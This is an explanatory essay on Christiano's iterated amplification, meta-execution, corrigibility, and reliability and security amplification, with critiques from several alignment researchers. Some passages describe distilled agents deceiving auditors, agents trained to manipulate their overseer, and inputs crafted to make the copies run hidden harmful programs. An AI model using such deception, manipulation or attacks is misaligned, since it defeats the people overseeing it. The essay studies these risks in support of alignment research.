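| Questions per copy | 5 levels | 10 levels | 20 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
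| 2 | 31 | 1,023 | 1,048,575 |
| 3 | 121 | 29,524 | about 1.7 billion |
| 10 | 11,111 | about 1.1 billion | about 1.1 × 10¹⁹ |

In the comments on *Humans Consulting HCH*, cousin_it asked what ten levels with ten questions each could achieve. That arrangement amounts to about three million years of human work. Christiano thought it might be roughly enough to get from no calculus to general relativity, but said that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic.

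The tree also needs a way to keep people from running out of time while they wait for replies. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from Ought, a research organisation that worked on Christiano's ideas, considers stopping the clock while a person waits. But she could keep thinking during the pause, and if she did, the experiment would no longer test what people can do in a short time. Ought preferred to hand the work to someone new after each reply. The newcomer has only the notes that earlier workers left, so anything those workers understood but did not write down is lost.

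Much of the work is repeated. Vaniver noted that workers in different branches might prove the same lemma thousands of times. In the Turing machine example, reconstructing 1,000 steps without keeping any records would take at least about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ calls. But there are only about two million different questions, because each concerns one of 1,000 steps and one of about 2,000 tape positions. Ought therefore suggests *caching*, or saving each answer and reusing it when the same question comes up again, and also describes giving each question a budget of calls, which the worker divides among any further questions, as in Christiano's ALBA program.

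Iterated amplification, the method of Christiano and colleagues, trains an agent without building the whole tree. The human divides a question once, and the current trained agent answers each part directly. If the question has ten parts, a training example takes ten calls to the agent, however large the tree the agent has learned to imitate. If all goes well, the agent will eventually approximate an exponentially large team of copies of H.

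The learning algorithm limits how capable the resulting system can be. Christiano distinguished HCH, which can't be built, from a version that could be, in which an algorithm P predicts what a human would say after consulting P. This version can't be more capable than P, and Christiano's intuition was that it would probably fall short of P's full ability. He thought a system trained by reinforcement learning to earn the human's approval had a better chance of matching the ability of its own learning algorithm.

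## Meta-execution: a concrete scheme built from copies

The theory of reachability assumes an amplification procedure. Building one from copies of A requires deciding what each copy sees, what it can do next, and how its answers become an action. Christiano sketched four such schemes in an appendix to his October 2016 post. He then formalised the most general of them as *meta-execution*, in which copies of an agent make a decision by answering small questions about messages.

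### From a single hint to a shared memory

In the simplest scheme, one copy of A writes a hint for another, the leader, which then chooses the action. Christiano thought the pair might be smarter than A alone because together they have twice as long to think. The hint might not be very helpful, but it shouldn't be hard to write one that is better than nothing.

Ought describes a longer chain of the same kind. Each worker receives the problem, the number of turns remaining and the previous worker's partial answer. A long enough chain leaves time for a lot of sketching and revising, but each worker can only pass on notes that the next one can read in a few minutes.

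For the salt and sugar question, the hint might be to compare how much of each substance dissolves in a litre of water, but the leader has nobody to ask for the two amounts. Christiano's next scheme therefore lets the leader create new agents, copy existing ones, and ask them any question before it acts. The leader can then ask for each amount and compare the replies.

Because the leader's helpers still have to work alone, the leader must divide the task into questions that a single copy can answer. If the task needs a thousand such questions, the leader has to ask all thousand. Christiano removed this limit by letting every agent create other agents. In Ought's example, a worker who has to multiply 351 by 5,019 asks for 300 × 5,019 and 50 × 5,019. She then asks for the sum of those two results and 5,019, and replies 1,761,669. The workers who receive her questions can divide them further.

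In this recursive scheme, messages can also contain *pointers*, labels that give the recipient access to something without including it in the message. Suppose each agent in a chain remembers one item of a list and has a pointer to the next agent. The chain can hold a list of any length, and one agent can give the whole list to another by sending a pointer to the first agent in the chain. However, the leader still receives every observation directly, so the scheme fails if an observation is too long for A to read.

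Christiano's "universal" scheme adds a large external memory. The system writes each observation there and gives the leader its location. Any agent can run a program on the memory and see the result, and the leader can respond with a program's output instead of writing out an action. For instance, the leader could ask another agent whether an array in memory looks different from random bytes, even if the array is too long for either of them to read.

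With shared memory, a program can overwrite something another agent is relying on. Meta-execution keeps the pointers, but what they point to never changes.

### Messages and operations

A message in meta-execution consists of text and pointers to other messages or to agents. In one of Christiano's examples, a message asks for the smallest element of a list "according to [blue]", where [blue] is an agent. The list is itself a message, with a pointer [green] to its first element and a pointer [purple] to the rest. Anyone who reads the question sees these labels but not the messages or agents they point to. Messages that point to further messages can represent an object of any size.

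To choose an action, the system creates a copy of A and sends it the root question: "what should an agent in state [red] do after receiving input [blue]?" The state is what the agent carries over from earlier, and the input is its latest observation. At first the copy sees only the text of the question.

Christiano published code for the scheme under the username paulfchristiano, in *alba*, an implementation of his ALBA algorithm. A copy can perform four operations:

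| Operation | Command in *alba* | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Look at the message behind a pointer | `view` | 1 |
| Create a new agent | part of `ask` | 0 |
| Send an agent a message and see its reply | `ask` for a new agent, `ask@` for an existing one | 1, plus whatever the recipient spends |
| Reply, which ends the copy's work | `reply` | 0 |

Christiano described an optional budget that limits the number of operations the copies can use. The system gives the first copy a budget of, say, a billion operations. A copy that sends a message must give the recipient part of its budget, and the recipient returns whatever it doesn't use. A copy that runs out must reply immediately, but it can reply with an error message, explaining the problem and asking for more operations.

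### One decision from start to finish

Suppose an agent has to report the smallest of eight numbers: 31, 8, 47, 19, 5, 62, 23 and 14. One message describes the list as "the numbers in [left] followed by the numbers in [right]". The messages that [left] and [right] point to divide each half in the same way, down to messages of the form "the single number [item]". The starting budget is 100 operations.

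1. The system creates copy 1 and sends it the root question. Copy 1 looks at the input and reads "report the smallest number in [list]". It has 99 operations left.
2. Copy 1 asks a new agent, copy 2, for the smallest number in [list]. Sending the question costs one operation, and copy 1 hands over the other 98.
3. Copy 2 looks at [list] and sees two pointers, one for each half. It asks copy 3 for the smallest number in the left half and gives it 40 operations. Copy 2 keeps 56.
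4. Copy 3 looks at its half, sees two more pointers, and asks copy 4 about the first of them, which leads to 31 and 8. It gives copy 4 a budget of 15.
5. Copy 4 looks at its message and asks copies 5 and 6 about the two parts. Each of them finds a single item and replies with the pointer to it, without looking at the number. Copy 4 then looks at both numbers and replies with the pointer to 8. It has spent five operations and its helpers have spent two, so it returns eight.
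6. Copy 3 asks copy 7 about the other pair, 47 and 19, and receives a pointer to 19. It looks at 8 and 19, replies with the pointer to 8, and returns 21 of its 40 operations. Copy 2 now has 77.
7. Copy 2 asks copy 10 about the right half and gives it 40 operations. Copy 10 and its helpers follow the same procedure, and copy 2 receives a pointer to 5 and 21 unused operations. It has 57.
8. Copy 2 looks at 8 and 5, replies to copy 1 with the pointer to 5, and returns its last 55 operations. Copy 1 replies that the agent should output that number.

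The decision takes 16 copies and 45 operations:

| Copies | Operations each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Copy 1, which reads the instruction and passes it on | 2 | 2 |
| Seven copies that divide a list and compare two numbers | 5 | 35 |
| Eight copies that find a single item | 1 | 8 |
| All 16 copies | | 45 |

No copy sees more than two of the eight numbers. Copy 2, which determines the answer, sees only 8 and 5, and copy 1 sees none.

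For a list of *n* numbers, where *n* is a power of two, this procedure takes 6*n* − 3 operations. A list of 1,048,576 numbers would take about 6.3 million operations, well within Christiano's budget of a billion, and no copy would have to look at more than two of the numbers.

The way the system stores the list affects how many operations it takes and how many copies must wait on one another. If each message gave the first number and a pointer to the rest, as in Christiano's example, a copy could ask for the smallest number in the rest and compare it with the first. The eight-number list would then take only 33 operations, but each copy would have to wait for the next, so a million numbers would need a chain of a million copies. With nested halves, that chain is only 22 copies long, and different copies can work on the two halves at the same time.

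Dividing the budget takes some judgement. Copy 2 sees only pointers, so it doesn't know how many numbers are in each half when it gives 40 operations to copy 3. The left half needs 19. If copy 2 had given copy 3 only ten, copy 3 would have run out and asked for more, and copy 2 would have had to decide whether to allocate more operations to a second attempt. Copy 2 could avoid this by giving copy 3 almost the whole budget, since unused operations are returned, but a wasteful copy 3 could then leave nothing for the right half.

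### Turning the reply into an action

The system still has to turn copy 1's reply, a message containing a pointer, into an action. It does this by asking more specific questions, starting with "What string should the agent output?" The answer is another message, so the system extracts the string by asking for its first character, then for the string without that character, and so on. For each character, it asks for the ASCII code, the number that represents that character in a computer. That answer is also a message, so the system asks whether the number is zero and whether it is even or odd.

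Christiano didn't write out the remaining steps, but the system could ask for half the number, rounded down, and repeat the questions until it reaches zero. The character "5" has the code 53. Halving gives 26, 13, 6, 3, 1 and 0, so the system asks three questions about each of the six nonzero numbers and one about 0, 19 in all. The odd and even answers, read from last to first, give 53 in binary, 110101.

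Every answer that the system itself has to process is therefore a yes or no, or an equally simple choice. If a copy gives any other answer, the system can repeat the question. Conventional software can carry out this part without understanding language, because copies of A do all the interpretation.

A copy is also asked what state the agent should end up in. The answer needs no parsing, since a state is itself a message. The new state might record that the smallest number so far is 5. When the next list arrives, the root question will include a pointer to that record, so a copy can compare the new list's smallest number with 5.

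### Why nothing changes

In the example, the copies never altered the list. If one had asked for a sorted version, it would have received a pointer to a new list, and the old pointer would still lead to the original. Programmers call this style *functional*, and Christiano compared his scheme to Lisp, a programming language often used this way.

Agents don't change either. If you ask the agent @7 a question, the reply comes with a pointer to a new agent, @8, which remembers the exchange. Because @7 stays as it was, you can ask it something else as though the conversation had never happened. This requires a digital agent that the system can save and copy. Nobody can save a person's mental state, so with human workers Ought again relies on written notes, and a follow-up question can go to someone new who has read them.

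Many other models of computation can calculate the same things, and Christiano accepted that at face value they would serve equally well. He chose a functional one because of how a copy should behave. In a program with changeable memory, each part relies on conventions about which data it may alter and when, and these conventions differ between programs. Copies of A would have to know the right ones from the beginning, so A would need a set suited to every task it might ever face.

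Suppose two copies share a list in memory. One sorts the list to find the smallest number. The other has already worked out that it needs the fifth number, which was 5 before the sort and is 23 afterwards. The first copy's answer is correct and the second copy's lookup is sensible, but the second copy gets the wrong number because the two had not agreed on whether sorting was allowed.

In meta-execution, a copy can affect the others only through its messages. It only has to work out which message to send back, without knowing who else might use the list or why. Christiano thought people's implicit notion of an accurate and helpful reply was enough for this. Ought similarly instructs each worker to return whatever is most helpful to the agent that created her.

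This makes good behaviour simpler to state, but a copy may still lack information it needs to be helpful. If someone asks it for an area, the best unit depends on how they will use the answer, so a question that doesn't state the purpose can get an accurate but useless reply. Christiano doubted that the scheme could vary much without becoming a good deal uglier, but said he would be curious to hear of any comparably natural alternative.

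### Three ingredients

Christiano summarised meta-execution as annotated functional programming, strong HCH and a level of indirection. HCH is the tree of people who consult copies of themselves.

*Annotated functional programming* adds pointers to the messages. In Ought's version, a worker can ask "What is [300] * [5019]?" and the recipient sees "What is #1 * #2?" She can look at either number, or use it without looking, for example by asking someone else whether #1 equals 1. A book can be split into a chain of messages, each containing a sentence or two and a pointer to the next, so that someone can start summarizing it without receiving the whole text. Without pointers, workers could not even start sorting a list of a million items, because the list would not fit into the first message.

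Ordinary HCH sends each question to a fresh copy. *Strong HCH*, as Ought describes it, lets an agent ask a follow-up question to a copy that remembers their earlier exchange. After asking for the size of an American football field, for example, the agent can ask "What about a soccer field?" Messages can also contain pointers to agents, so one agent could ask another to have two others debate a question and to list their arguments.

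Other authors use the name "strong HCH" differently. In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, it means HCH with pointers to text of any length. The post proves that it can solve every problem in R, the class of yes-or-no questions that some program can always settle in finite time. *Weak HCH accesses EXP* proves only that HCH without pointers can solve the problems in EXP.

The proof for R, like the one for EXP, has workers simulate a Turing machine. Each worker receives the machine's state, the symbol it is reading, and pointers to the tape on the left and on the right. The tape on each side is a linked list that begins next to the current position, so the worker can carry out one step by looking at the nearest symbols and then pass the result to another worker. Her work doesn't grow with the length of the tape. Without pointers, she would have to copy out the tape or use the method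 in the EXP proof, which identifies each moment by its step number. If the machine ran for much longer than exponential time, the step numbers would be too long to write in a message.

Both proofs assume that workers are reliable and that training produces an optimal model. A commenter on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* doubted that complexity classes describe people well, since the commenter could solve small puzzles from a theoretically hard class but couldn't multiply a trillion numbers, which is theoretically easy. The result for R also ignores the amount of computation required. Simulating a trillion steps takes about a trillion messages, a thousand times more than a limit of a billion operations allows.

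*Indirection* means that the copies receive a question about what an agent facing the task should do, instead of the task itself, with the details behind pointers. Ought's illustration puts even the task's wording behind pointers. The task is a message that describes a question as one word followed by others, and each word is a message that describes a letter followed by more letters. To read a four-letter word, a copy would have to look at eight messages, four containing a letter and four pointing to a letter and the rest of the word.

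On a forum for AI alignment research, Donovan wrote that he wasn't sure what the indirection was doing, and asked what meta-execution would look like without it. He guessed that the tree would start with the specific question to be answered, which in training would be the sort of question that the trained agent should eventually handle well. He also asked whether the other two ingredients mainly amplify capability, while indirection mainly amplifies security.

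The example with eight numbers partly supports Donovan's guess. Without indirection, the example would begin with copy 2 and the question "what is the smallest number in [list]?" The copies would find the same answer in 43 operations instead of 45, so indirection adds no ability here. Ought also gives a security reason for indirection, since a worker who would malfunction if she saw the whole task may be safe if she sees only small pieces. In Christiano's later essay *Universality and security amplification*, meta-execution is the first step in a plan to break up every complicated input this way.

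Indirection also lets the system run an agent that acts repeatedly, such as one that holds a conversation, because the root question refers to a state and an input. A system that only answered separate questions would need some other way to remember what had already happened. With indirection, the system can also reuse its work, because a step that a copy chose without looking at what a pointer refers to suits anything the pointer could have referred to.

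Meta-execution takes extra work. In Ought's account, a group of workers replaces the single worker who would have chosen each step. If a computation has 45 steps and choosing each one takes 45 operations, the total is 2,025 operations. Another round of the same kind would raise the total to more than 91,000. Distillation after each round is supposed to prevent this growth.

### Pointers and budgets in Ought's taxonomy

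Ought thinks the system can usually treat a Google or Wikipedia search as an unchanging message, because the results change slowly compared with the time needed to solve a problem. It can't treat everything outside itself this way. A user in a conversation remembers what the system has already told her, so two copies can't each continue the conversation from the same earlier point.

Ought considers two ways of handling this. One is a *resource pointer*, which nobody can duplicate. A copy that passes it on loses access to the user, and sending her a message uses the pointer up. Her reply arrives with a new one, so only one copy can speak to her at any time. The other way is indirection, where the system puts the current transcript behind an ordinary pointer and asks the copies what message to send next. After the user responds, it asks again with the longer transcript. This keeps everything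 purely functional, but the system must rerun the whole computation for each message unless it can tell which parts the new reply affects.

A pointer can also refer to the computation itself. Ought proposes a `reflect` command that gives a worker access to the whole tree of questions and answers, so that she can ask others to examine it. They might find out which parts used most of the budget, or whether any part involved an exhaustive search through millions of possibilities. If the tree includes the questions that led to her own, she can also find out which unit of area would be most useful. In *alba*, the command of the same name only returns a pointer to the agent that uses it, so that the agent can refer to itself in a message.

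Reflection is meant to catch failures that no single worker can see, but Ought points out that it may be circular. The workers would have to examine a huge computation in small pieces, which is itself a hard problem. If they can't yet solve hard problems that way, they may be unable to use reflection to find out why.

A reply in meta-execution is final, so the system keeps any mistake in it. Suppose the copy that compared 5 and 62 had replied with the pointer to 62. Even if every later comparison were correct, the system would report 8, because no other copy would see the 5. Ought's proposed remedy is *persistence*, in which each question starts with the answer "I don't know" and workers return to it repeatedly to make small improvements. When an answer changes, the system marks the work that relied on it as out of date and in need of revision.

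Budgets would also work differently under persistence. Ought's best guess is that each question should start with a small share of its parent's budget and receive more later. Each increase would mark the question's record as out of date, and a worker would then revise the answer using the larger budget. Copy 2 in the example could have given each half a few operations, seen how far they got, and added more where necessary. An algorithm would have to choose which question to work on next, because each worker sees only one record. Ought suggests that going through all the records repeatedly might be good enough in theory, although the order could matter a lot for efficiency.

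Persistence allows answers to change, but a change spreads only between a question and the answers it depends on. If an answer changes, the worker who asked for it gets a chance to respond. That chance was missing with shared memory, where the copy that wanted the fifth number had no way of knowing that anyone had sorted the list.

### Running the scheme by hand

One version of *alba* lets a person take the place of A. It shows her a message, waits for her to type a command and caches her choice. Pointers make caching much more useful. In an example from Ought, a worker finds the length of a list by first asking whether it is empty. If it is, she replies with zero. Otherwise, she asks for the length of the list without its first item and adds one. None of these decisions depends on what the list contains, so once the system has cached them, it can handle a list of any length, as long as it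 can tell whether a list is empty and add one to a number.

The seven copies in the example that divided a list also looked at numbers, so the system could reuse their decisions only when the same numbers came up again. If they had left each comparison to another copy, the example would have taken 52 operations instead of 45. But all seven would then have made identical choices, apart from how much budget to pass on, and a person would have needed to show the system only once how to divide a list.

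Christiano wrote *alba* to specify exactly how the system would work, using simple stand-ins for the powerful learning algorithms it would need. Its documentation lists several "deal-breaking problems" and warns that the system would not be aligned if someone used it with powerful AI. The version with a person in it runs, but the documentation suggests that getting it to do anything would be hard.

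Christiano had also tried meta-execution in an earlier programming project called dwimmer. The experience made him significantly more optimistic that people could break reasoning down in this way, but left him ambivalent about whether it was practical for automating programming in the short term.

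## What amplification was supposed to preserve

Meta-execution was meant to make a group of copies more capable than any one of them, but the group also had to keep working for the same person. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Christiano imagined an AI system that defends its particle accelerator design with a physics argument nobody can follow. A stronger overseer could judge the design for the people in charge, but they could rely on its judgement only if it still pursued their goals.

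### The argument by induction

An *invariant* is a property that holds at the start and that no later step destroys. The invariant Christiano wanted is that the agent is *aligned*, meaning that it is trying to do what its user wants. Each round should produce a stronger agent that is still aligned. If Aₙ is the agent after *n* rounds, the argument has three premises:

1. The first policy, A₀, is aligned.
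2. If Aₙ is aligned, so is Aₙ⁺, which combines many copies of it.
3. If Aₙ⁺ is aligned, so is Aₙ₊₁, the agent distilled from it, because distillation loses nothing that matters.

The second and third premises carry alignment from A₀ to A₁, from A₁ to A₂, and so on for any number of rounds.

Christiano aimed only for a final agent that tries to help and matches the ability of some known but unaligned learning algorithm. As William Saunders notes in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), such an agent may still misunderstand its user, take a catastrophic action by mistake, or be unable to design a safe successor.

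An agent's alignment also depends on its task and what it is able to do. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* gives the example of a spam filter, which is aligned with its users as long as it can't influence which messages people send or receive. Each new agent takes on harder tasks than the last and has more options. The induction therefore has to show that Aₙ₊₁ is aligned on the new tasks, with its new powers, which is harder and much more useful than showing that it is still aligned on the old ones.

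The first premise is the easiest to defend, because the builders choose the starting point. If they start from the empty policy, the first amplified policy is just a person. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano accepted as a reasonable account of his views, suggests starting from a question-answering system trained on Wikipedia, with strict limits on how long it can reflect. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written at length about the approach, pointed out that the choice of person matters too, because the method will not work if she is a religious fanatic who wants to promote her own values.

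The third premise is harder. Yudkowsky accepted that an exact imitation of a good person would be exactly as good as that person, and this idea interested him most in Christiano's work. But an imitation that is only hard to tell apart from the original could differ in any way that people can't detect. For example, he said, it is easy to check that a program solves Rubik's Cubes, but hard to check that it doesn't also do something else, such as use the computer's memory to transmit phone signals. Exact imitation is also very demanding. A person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper.

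Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and did not rely on it. In the FAQ, imitation mainly gets the new agent started. The amplified agent then continues the training with rewards. It audits the new agent's decisions at random, questions it about its reasoning, and punishes it severely for any deception. Suppose a successful deception is worth 1 to the new agent and audits cover 1% of its decisions. Deception then has an expected value of 0.99 minus 1% of the penalty, so a penalty above 99 makes honesty the better policy. This works only if the auditor recognises the deception, so the new agent must be weaker than Aₙ⁺, although it is stronger than Aₙ.

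*AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, a post from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, reports that developers can now cheaply reproduce most or all of a model's performance by distillation, which trains an initially weaker model to imitate its outputs. The post considers using distillation to remove misalignment, in the hope that the new model will copy the old one's abilities without its bad motives. It calls such techniques mildly to moderately promising, but says their effectiveness is tricky to reason about. If distillation can copy abilities without bad motives, it might also copy them without good ones, so a distilled model's high performance is weak evidence for the third premise.

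### Aligned parts and the whole

The second premise is the one about amplification itself, and it does not hold in general. The FAQ describes a user who wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One group of agents suggests getting more views. Another group, which doesn't know the purpose of that subgoal, achieves it by counting every view three times. Every agent does what it was asked, but the user earns nothing extra.

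The second group lacked context. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* makes the same point with an agent that has to drive someone to an important meeting and finds a pigeon on the road. The decision to brake may depend on whether the bird is a common city pigeon or the last male of its species. The agent needs either the full context or instructions for every such choice. Giving every agent the full context defeats the purpose of dividing the task, and nobody can write instructions that cover everything.

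In his 2018 critique, Yudkowsky described a group of workers whose goodwill would not affect what they produced together. Each worker exists for one day, starts out knowing only arithmetic, and can learn algebra by the evening. Together they have to produce a design that uses Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that uses both the slope of the error and how that slope changes. Yudkowsky chose it because he knew of no everyday comparison that would explain it well enough to someone without calculus. If the workers succeed by following rules for passing notes, with each performing one small step of a calculation that none of them understands, the result will be the same whether or not they are kind and honest. Letting them break the rules when their conscience objects makes no difference, because none of them can tell whether the method is serving a good purpose or a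 bad one.

The group that found the smallest of eight numbers was in the same position, because the copy that compared 31 with 8 couldn't tell whether the numbers were suppliers' prices or the number of guards at eight banks. In the proofs about HCH, each worker carries out one step of a Turing machine and can't tell what the machine is computing. In those proofs, the division of work that makes the group so capable also prevents its members' good intentions from affecting the result.

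Christiano replied that he had never argued that a system made of aligned neurons must be aligned. He thought misalignment comes from specific pressures that optimise for the wrong thing. He therefore planned to start with weak agents that contain no such optimisation, combine them in a way that adds ability without introducing any, and repeat. He agreed that aligned agents could together carry out an unaligned optimisation, and that this would put everyone "back to square one". He thought the disagreement was about whether thinking can be divided up without this happening, and hoped to settle it by testing simple tasks on which their intuitions differed.

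This reply replaces the second premise with a weaker one, that the whole is aligned if its parts are aligned and the method of combining them adds no harmful optimisation. The weaker premise is much more plausible, but someone now has to show that each method adds no harmful optimisation, and even methods that look harmless can add some.

A copy that has to decide what action the user wants might ask one helper what the user's values are and another what action is best according to those values. Saunders gives this as an example of a bad division. Although both helpers mean well, the second will optimise for the first one's description, including any errors in it. Christiano recommended asking the second helper instead what the copy should do *given that* this description is its best guess. For example, suppose an assistant is 90% sure that its user wants the cheapest flight and 10% sure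 that she can't travel overnight. An agent that simply optimises for the cheapest flight will book the night flight, while one that treats the description as a guess may ask her first.

The person can also introduce harmful optimisation. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* describes a case in which she has several copies of the agent work on a plan and stops them all as soon as one produces a plan she likes. Distillation then favours agents that get her approval quickly, and after a few rounds they may be very good at manipulating her. She may also distrust the people who will oversee later, stronger agents, and use her assistants to find the wording most likely to influence them. Even if her reasons are unselfish, this could train the next agent to manipulate people.

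### Corrigibility as the invariant

By the time of Yudkowsky's critique, Christiano had already changed what he wanted the induction to preserve. His June 2017 essay *Corrigibility* uses the word *corrigible* for systems that help their users find and correct mistakes in the AI, stay informed about what it does, clarify their own preferences, and keep effective control of their resources. Other writers had mostly used the word for narrower behaviour, such as allowing people to switch a system off. Christiano had previously tried to show that amplification keeps an agent "benign", meaning that it optimises in accordance with its users' preferences, but he now thought he should have been arguing for corrigibility.

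Christiano's main reason was that corrigibility can survive small errors. An agent with a slightly wrong picture of its user's values will normally build successors with the same error, or a larger one. A corrigible agent wants its successors to share the user's values, and even if it knows them only approximately, it knows she would like the approximation to improve. He compared ordinary value transfer to walking along a balance beam, and corrigibility to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a small step to one side leads back to the middle.

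Suppose that each round of amplification adds 1 unit of error and that the agent stops correcting itself when the error exceeds 10. Without correction, the agent passes that limit in the eleventh round. If it removes a quarter of its existing error in every round, the error levels off at 4, because a quarter of 4 is the 1 unit that each round adds. Amplification can then continue indefinitely. But a single round that added 10 units could push the error past the limit, and the agent would then stop correcting itself, so the error would not come back down.

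If each assistant in a long chain hands its task to another, the hundredth may have a badly distorted idea of what the user wants. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* therefore describes the invariant as alignment combined with extreme caution about whether the agent is aligned and cautious enough. An assistant that isn't sure what the user would approve of asks its overseer. If the overseer isn't sure either, it asks its own overseer, and so on up to the user if necessary.

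Christiano did not have a formal definition of corrigibility and did not expect to find one simple enough to program. He hoped that agents would learn corrigibility while people supervised their reasoning, since he thought it required only a rough understanding of people. He thought there was about an even chance that a clean concept of corrigibility exists, one that people can state in advance and use to analyse AI systems. According to the FAQ, he would be far more pessimistic about his whole programme if corrigibility could not be learned or was not robust. Wei Dai warned that corrigibility might only seem simple, since learning values had also looked easier before people examined it closely.

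Yudkowsky objected that an AI system might seem corrigible while it is less intelligent than people, then behave in extreme ways when it reconsiders the same principle once it is more intelligent. Christiano answered that corrigibility would shape how the agent reasons, rather than being a rule it could reconsider. However, training may not produce this kind of reasoning, because it can only reward corrigible behaviour that the overseer recognises, and an agent's motives are hard to measure.

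Corrigibility also gives little protection in the case of the workers and their calculation. A worker who wants to keep the user informed can report that she multiplied two numbers, but she can't report what the calculation is for. Asking someone higher up helps only if that person knows its purpose. At least one copy must therefore understand each method well enough to tell what it optimises for, and the others must be able to consult that copy.

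### Making failures rarer

Christiano accepted that corrigibility doesn't protect against failures in the learned system itself. Even if each copy is almost always corrigible, a large group may not be. If each copy has a 1% chance of failing completely and one failure ruins the result, a group of 16 copies, as in the eight-number example, fails 14.9% of the time, and a group of 1,000 fails almost every time. Each new round of amplification would make failure more likely.

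*Reliability amplification*, which Christiano proposed in October 2016, is meant to counteract this by combining copies so that the whole fails less often than one copy does. In the simplest version, three copies answer the same question and the majority wins. If each copy fails with probability ε, independently of the others, the majority is wrong when exactly two fail or when all three do:

3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³ = 3ε² − 2ε³

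| One copy fails | The majority of three fails |
|---|---|
| 60% | 64.8% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 2.8% |
| 1% | 0.03% |
| 0.1% | 0.0003% |

Adding more copies to a vote makes the error fall exponentially if each copy is right more often than not, but voting makes things worse if each copy is usually wrong.

Ordinary voting needs a single right answer that all the working copies will give. The tasks Christiano had in mind often have many good answers, so he proposed that three copies talk for a while and each suggest an action. They then vote for every suggestion they find acceptable, and the system picks at random among those with the most votes. If each copy has a chance ε of being bad, the chance that exactly one is bad is about 3ε. If the other two can't tell which one it is, the system picks the bad suggestion a third of the time, so the failure rate is still ε. If they can detect it well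 enough that the system picks it only a fifth of the time, the rate falls to 0.6ε, and repeating the procedure reduces it further.

For tasks with many steps, the procedure also requires the copies to agree on a shared plan that any of them could continue. Otherwise, each copy may have a different plan in mind, and choosing one copy's first step makes the group depend on that copy. The copies must also be about equally able, because a malicious copy that is much smarter than the others could persuade them. Criticising each other's suggestions takes time away from the task.

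Reliability amplification costs some ability, while capability amplification costs some reliability. Suppose that a capability step adds Δ′ to an agent's ability and multiplies its failure rate by R′, and that a reliability step divides the failure rate by R and subtracts Δ from its ability. Christiano's condition for gaining on both counts is

Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R

For example, suppose a capability step adds 3 units of ability but makes failures 16 times as common, while a reliability step makes failures 10 times rarer but reduces ability by 1 unit. One capability step followed by two reliability steps then adds 1 unit of ability and makes failures 6.25 times rarer. Christiano thought the condition was plausible but far from certain.

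All of this assumes that copies fail independently, but copies of the same model often won't. They have the same weights and training, so a question that misleads one will tend to mislead the others. Suppose each copy fails 1% of the time and half of those failures affect all the copies at once. A majority vote among three then fails about 0.51% of the time, instead of the 0.03% it would if failures were independent. With a thousand copies, it still fails about 0.5% of the time, because the vote removes only the errors the copies don't share.

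In the extreme case, an agent always fails on 1% of questions and never on the rest, so voting leaves its average failure rate at 1%. A commenter on Christiano's proposal noticed this and added that if an agent is likely but not certain to fail on a question, voting makes failure on that question more likely, raising a 90% chance, for instance, to 97.2%. The commenter concluded that reliability amplification deals only with failures that happen by chance, and that failures caused by particular inputs need a different remedy.

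### Making bad inputs harder to find

Christiano called that remedy *security amplification*. He measured a policy's security by how hard it is to find an input that makes it behave badly. The input might be a trick, a threat, or something that exploits a fault in the software a person uses to read messages. An agent trained to imitate people will probably inherit their weaknesses, and an extensive search for approval will tend to find them. Some bad inputs can remain, as long as finding one takes so much work that it never happens.

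Christiano wanted each round to multiply the difficulty of an attack. If an attack on the first agent takes one day, ten rounds that each double the time raise it to 1,024 days, while ten rounds that each add a day raise it to only 11. As with reliability, the method needs a reasonably good starting agent, because it probably can't fix one that fails on many ordinary inputs.

He hoped that meta-execution could do this, since no copy has to see the whole input. Suppose an agent fails whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". An attacker can defeat a single agent by sending it that phrase. In meta-execution, one copy might see only the word "solitaire", while another sees a message saying that someone is not doing [x], where [x] points to the rest of the meaning. The group can understand the sentence without any copy reading all of it. The copies can also vary their wording at random,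 so that an attacker can't easily predict what any of them will see. These precautions would not be enough if the dangerous phrase were as common as "one more".

Bad arguments are harder to defend against than bad phrases, because the group eventually has to judge whether the argument is sound. Christiano suggested checking it in the abstract, by asking whether [x] follows from [a] and [b] and then whether those steps ought to convince anyone. He saw that an argument might pass this check, a check of the check, and so on without end. Such an argument would be an obstruction, since no number of rounds would make the system safe from it. But he had trouble imagining one that was plainly wrong, and he wasn't sure that one that passed every check would count as a trick.

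In 2018 Eric Langlois responded to Christiano's public request for criticisms by objecting to the whole approach. Because meta-execution can run any program, an input could contain a program that the copies would run together, with each seeing only a harmless piece. Langlois pointed out that computer systems often accidentally gain the ability to run any program. In an attack called return-oriented programming, the attacker strings together fragments of code already in the system instead of adding new code. Showing each copy less may protect it individually, but can also make it harder for the group to notice an attack.

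This objection is Yudkowsky's counterexample with an attacker choosing the calculation. It shows that making each copy safe is not enough, but it doesn't prove that security amplification must fail. A group that can run any program won't necessarily run one hidden in a letter, and the attacker still has to find an input that makes it do so. Christiano later added a note to his proposal saying that he still found the basic approach plausible, but that meta-execution could not work on its own.

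### How much an overseer should see

Security amplification depends on keeping each copy's view small, and Saunders noticed that Christiano's writings contained two very different ideas of how small. A *high-bandwidth* overseer is a person who has between 15 minutes and a day for each task and can read as much as the time allows. A *low-bandwidth* overseer sees only inputs from a limited set and passes everything else along without looking at it. Christiano guessed that a set of about 10⁸ possible inputs would probably be safe and that one of 10³⁰ would probably not be. Saunders worked out roughly what such limits would allow:

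| What the overseer sees | 10⁸ possible inputs | 10³⁰ possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any sequence from a 10,000-word vocabulary | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any sequence of lowercase letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| A greyscale image with 16 shades | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

People could check all 10⁸ inputs in the smaller set. At one minute per input, a thousand people working full time could write down a response to each in less than a year, and others could review the responses. The resulting table could replace the overseer, and no threat or clever argument could corrupt it. Nobody could build such a table for 10³⁰ inputs. A high-bandwidth overseer can read a whole argument and be misled by it. She may then write messages that corrupt the copies who read them, and the danger grows with the number of copies.

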